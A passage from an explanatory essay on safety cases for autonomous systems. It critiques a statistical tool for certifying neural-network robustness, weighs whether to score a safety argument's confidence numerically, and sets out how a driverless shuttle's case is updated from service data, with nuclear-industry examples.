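The fitted curve lets the tool estimate the probability of failures too rare to appear in the sample, but the check for normality barely tests the part of the curve used for these estimates. A probability of 1 in a billion lies six standard deviations from the centre, while a sample of 1,000 variations rarely reaches beyond about three. Suppose sunlight from one narrow angle blinds the network in 1 of 100,000 variations of an image. A sample of 1,000 has a 99% chance of including no such failure, and the curve could then put the probability at 1 in a billion, which is 10,000 times too low.

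Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores are not always normally distributed. When random typing errors were added to text for language models, the scores often failed the normality check even after transformation. The estimates were still close: 94.44% and 93.94% of variations handled correctly, compared with true figures of 94.61% and 93.84%. But the second estimate understates the failure rate, so it isn't an upper bound. An error of a tenth of a percentage point hardly matters when 6% of cases fail, but it is a million times larger than a failure limit of 1 in a billion.

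If the scores aren't normal, one suggested option is to redefine the range of variations until the scores are. This would undermine the first stage, because the range is supposed to reflect what happens on the road, whether or not the tool can handle it. The other suggested option, checking every possible variation, is impractical for large networks.

Their example is an automatic braking system with a limit of one failure per billion hours, divided among glare, lens damage and sensor noise according to how often each occurs. They present it as a proof of concept and report no measured failure rate. Certifying a limit this low with Hoeffding's inequality would take far too many trials. The limit is also per hour, while the bound is per judgement. A camera that judges ten images a second makes 36,000 judgements an hour, so to guarantee the hourly limit with the union bound, each judgement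 could have only about a 3 in 100 trillion chance of failure. Because the tool starts from correctly classified images, a network that misses 1 pedestrian in 100 in ordinary pictures could still get a good score.

The first stage of the proposal is the more valuable one because it makes an authority state publicly how much risk it accepts before the developer knows what the system can achieve. It also produces a certificate whose claim others can test and refute. An authority could keep this stage and require different evidence in the second, such as counts of failures in complete crossings. The authority would also have to limit the number of attempts, because a developer who kept retraining and retesting an unsafe network could eventually get a certificate by luck.

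### Putting a number on the whole argument

The shuttle's case combines calculations with judgements, and safety engineers disagree about whether to express the judgements as probabilities. Rushby thinks they should, at least for software. The top-level claims in a case are usually about probabilities, while a proof or a code review produces a verdict about correctness. An assessor who states a probability that the software is imperfect can include that verdict in the same calculation as the top-level claims.

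Bertolino and Strigini show why this can matter with the example of an airliner type that might make 3.6 million flights in its lifetime. Even if a critical system failed only once in 10 million flights, there would be a 30% chance of at least one failure over that lifetime. But if an assessor could justify 90% confidence that the system has no dangerous faults, the chance of a failure would be at most 10%, however many flights there were. In Bertolino and Strigini's experience, people who build critical software also think of an extra check as raising the chance that no dangerous fault remains, rather than as lowering the failure rate.

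A calculation can also show how much the safety case depends on judgement. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure of each of the nine claims in the shuttle's table. By the union bound, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 9%. If the collision probability in that case were 1 in 10,000, the doubt alone would add a risk of up to 9 in a million, which is 180 times the accepted risk.

The objection is that nobody knows where the 99% comes from. Bertolino and Strigini themselves observe that the relevant statistics, such as how often formal proofs have missed defects in similar programs, are not being collected. Rushby notes that an older aviation standard set 57 objectives for software whose failure would be "major" and 65 for software whose failure would be "hazardous". The corresponding failure probabilities are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million, and he asks why eight more objectives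 should make failure a hundred times less likely. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, similarly says there is no universally agreed method for quantifying the reliability of digital systems in a way that suits its decisions.

In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Littlewood and Ladkin (2015) defend statistical evaluation as an increasingly important technique, though they found little practical guidance on it. Statistical evaluation is easier to defend than a score for a whole argument because it uses data from counting failures in tests.

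A total score can also fall when the argument improves. If an engineer replaces one claim held at 99% with ten more detailed ones at 99% each, the guaranteed confidence falls to 90%, although the shuttle is unchanged and the argument is probably better. An engineer who forgets about low sun gets a higher score than one who lists it and admits some doubt. A regulator who set a pass mark for the score would therefore reward short and incomplete arguments.

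The critics are right about pass marks, but the doubt remains whether or not anyone calculates it. ONR's limit of 1 in 10,000 is a sensible compromise because it allows for doubt by ruling out very small numbers, without requiring anyone to quantify that doubt. For the shuttle, rough percentages would still help the operator decide which claim to work on next, as long as nobody treats their total as a measurement.

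### Updating the case

A good service record can extend a safety case to new conditions as well as confirm it. The shuttle needs another 825,000 clean supervised crossings in fog before it can cross in fog unsupervised. Only 1 crossing in 100 is foggy, so a fleet of 100 shuttles would take more than 11 years to complete them. The operator might therefore prefer to improve the fog sensor or the brake.

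Collisions are too rare to serve as a warning, since the fleet would have one about every 1,000 days at the accepted rate. Brake activations are more informative. The controller should make no more than 4 dangerous errors per million crossings, which the fleet completes in about 50 days. If the brake corrected 12 errors in the first million crossings, the claim about the controller would be very hard to believe even without a collision, because the chance of 12 or more at the claimed rate is about 1 in 1,100.

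The operator should decide in advance which findings withdraw which claims:

| Finding | What it undermines | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Too many brake activations | The limit on the controller's errors | Return to supervised crossings |
| A drift alarm, a new route or a higher speed limit | The resemblance between trials and service | Supervise crossings in the affected places |
| New controller software | The count of clean crossings | Start a new count, or justify keeping part of the old one |
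| One cause that disables both controller and brake | The multiplication of their failure rates | Stop crossing until the cause is removed |
| An error in the code that computes the bound | Every decision that used it | Stop the whole fleet |

The last two need the strongest response because every shuttle has the same design. A broken sensor on one vehicle affects only that vehicle's crossings.

Fixing a fault doesn't by itself restore the safety case. *Black Box Testing for Functional Safety* (Kuball, 2024) gives an example from EDF Energy, which runs nuclear power stations in the UK. A device had to raise an alarm if the strain it measured changed by more than 60 units over 7 seconds. In more than 3,000 randomised tests, it missed some changes just beyond the limit because an undocumented feature rounded the time setting down to the nearest 5 seconds. The engineers changed the configuration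 and ran a fresh set of tests, rather than just repeating the ones that had failed, and found no failures.

For safety-critical software, Littlewood likewise recommends counting only the failure-free running since the last fix. Even that may be too generous. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) shows that repeating the original test after a failure is not always the cautious choice, because the failure is itself evidence about the software's quality.

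Faults also tend to cluster. Daniels and Tudor cite a study of a numerical library in which about 80% of the components had no known defects, so finding one defect in a component makes it more likely to contain others. ONR therefore says that when independent checks find a significant number of faults, the operator must correct them, re-examine how the supplier produced the system, look for similar errors elsewhere, and repeat enough of the checks to show that the corrected system is fit for use.

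Sizewell B's operator also reviews its whole safety case periodically. The latest review covers 2025 to 2035 and includes the organisation and its staff as well as the equipment. A shuttle whose software changes every few weeks would need a review at each release, and somebody with the authority to halt the fleet between releases. That could be an independent assessor of the kind ONR's 2008 guidance called for, with financial autonomy, freedom to reach their own conclusions, and a direct route to the operator's main board.
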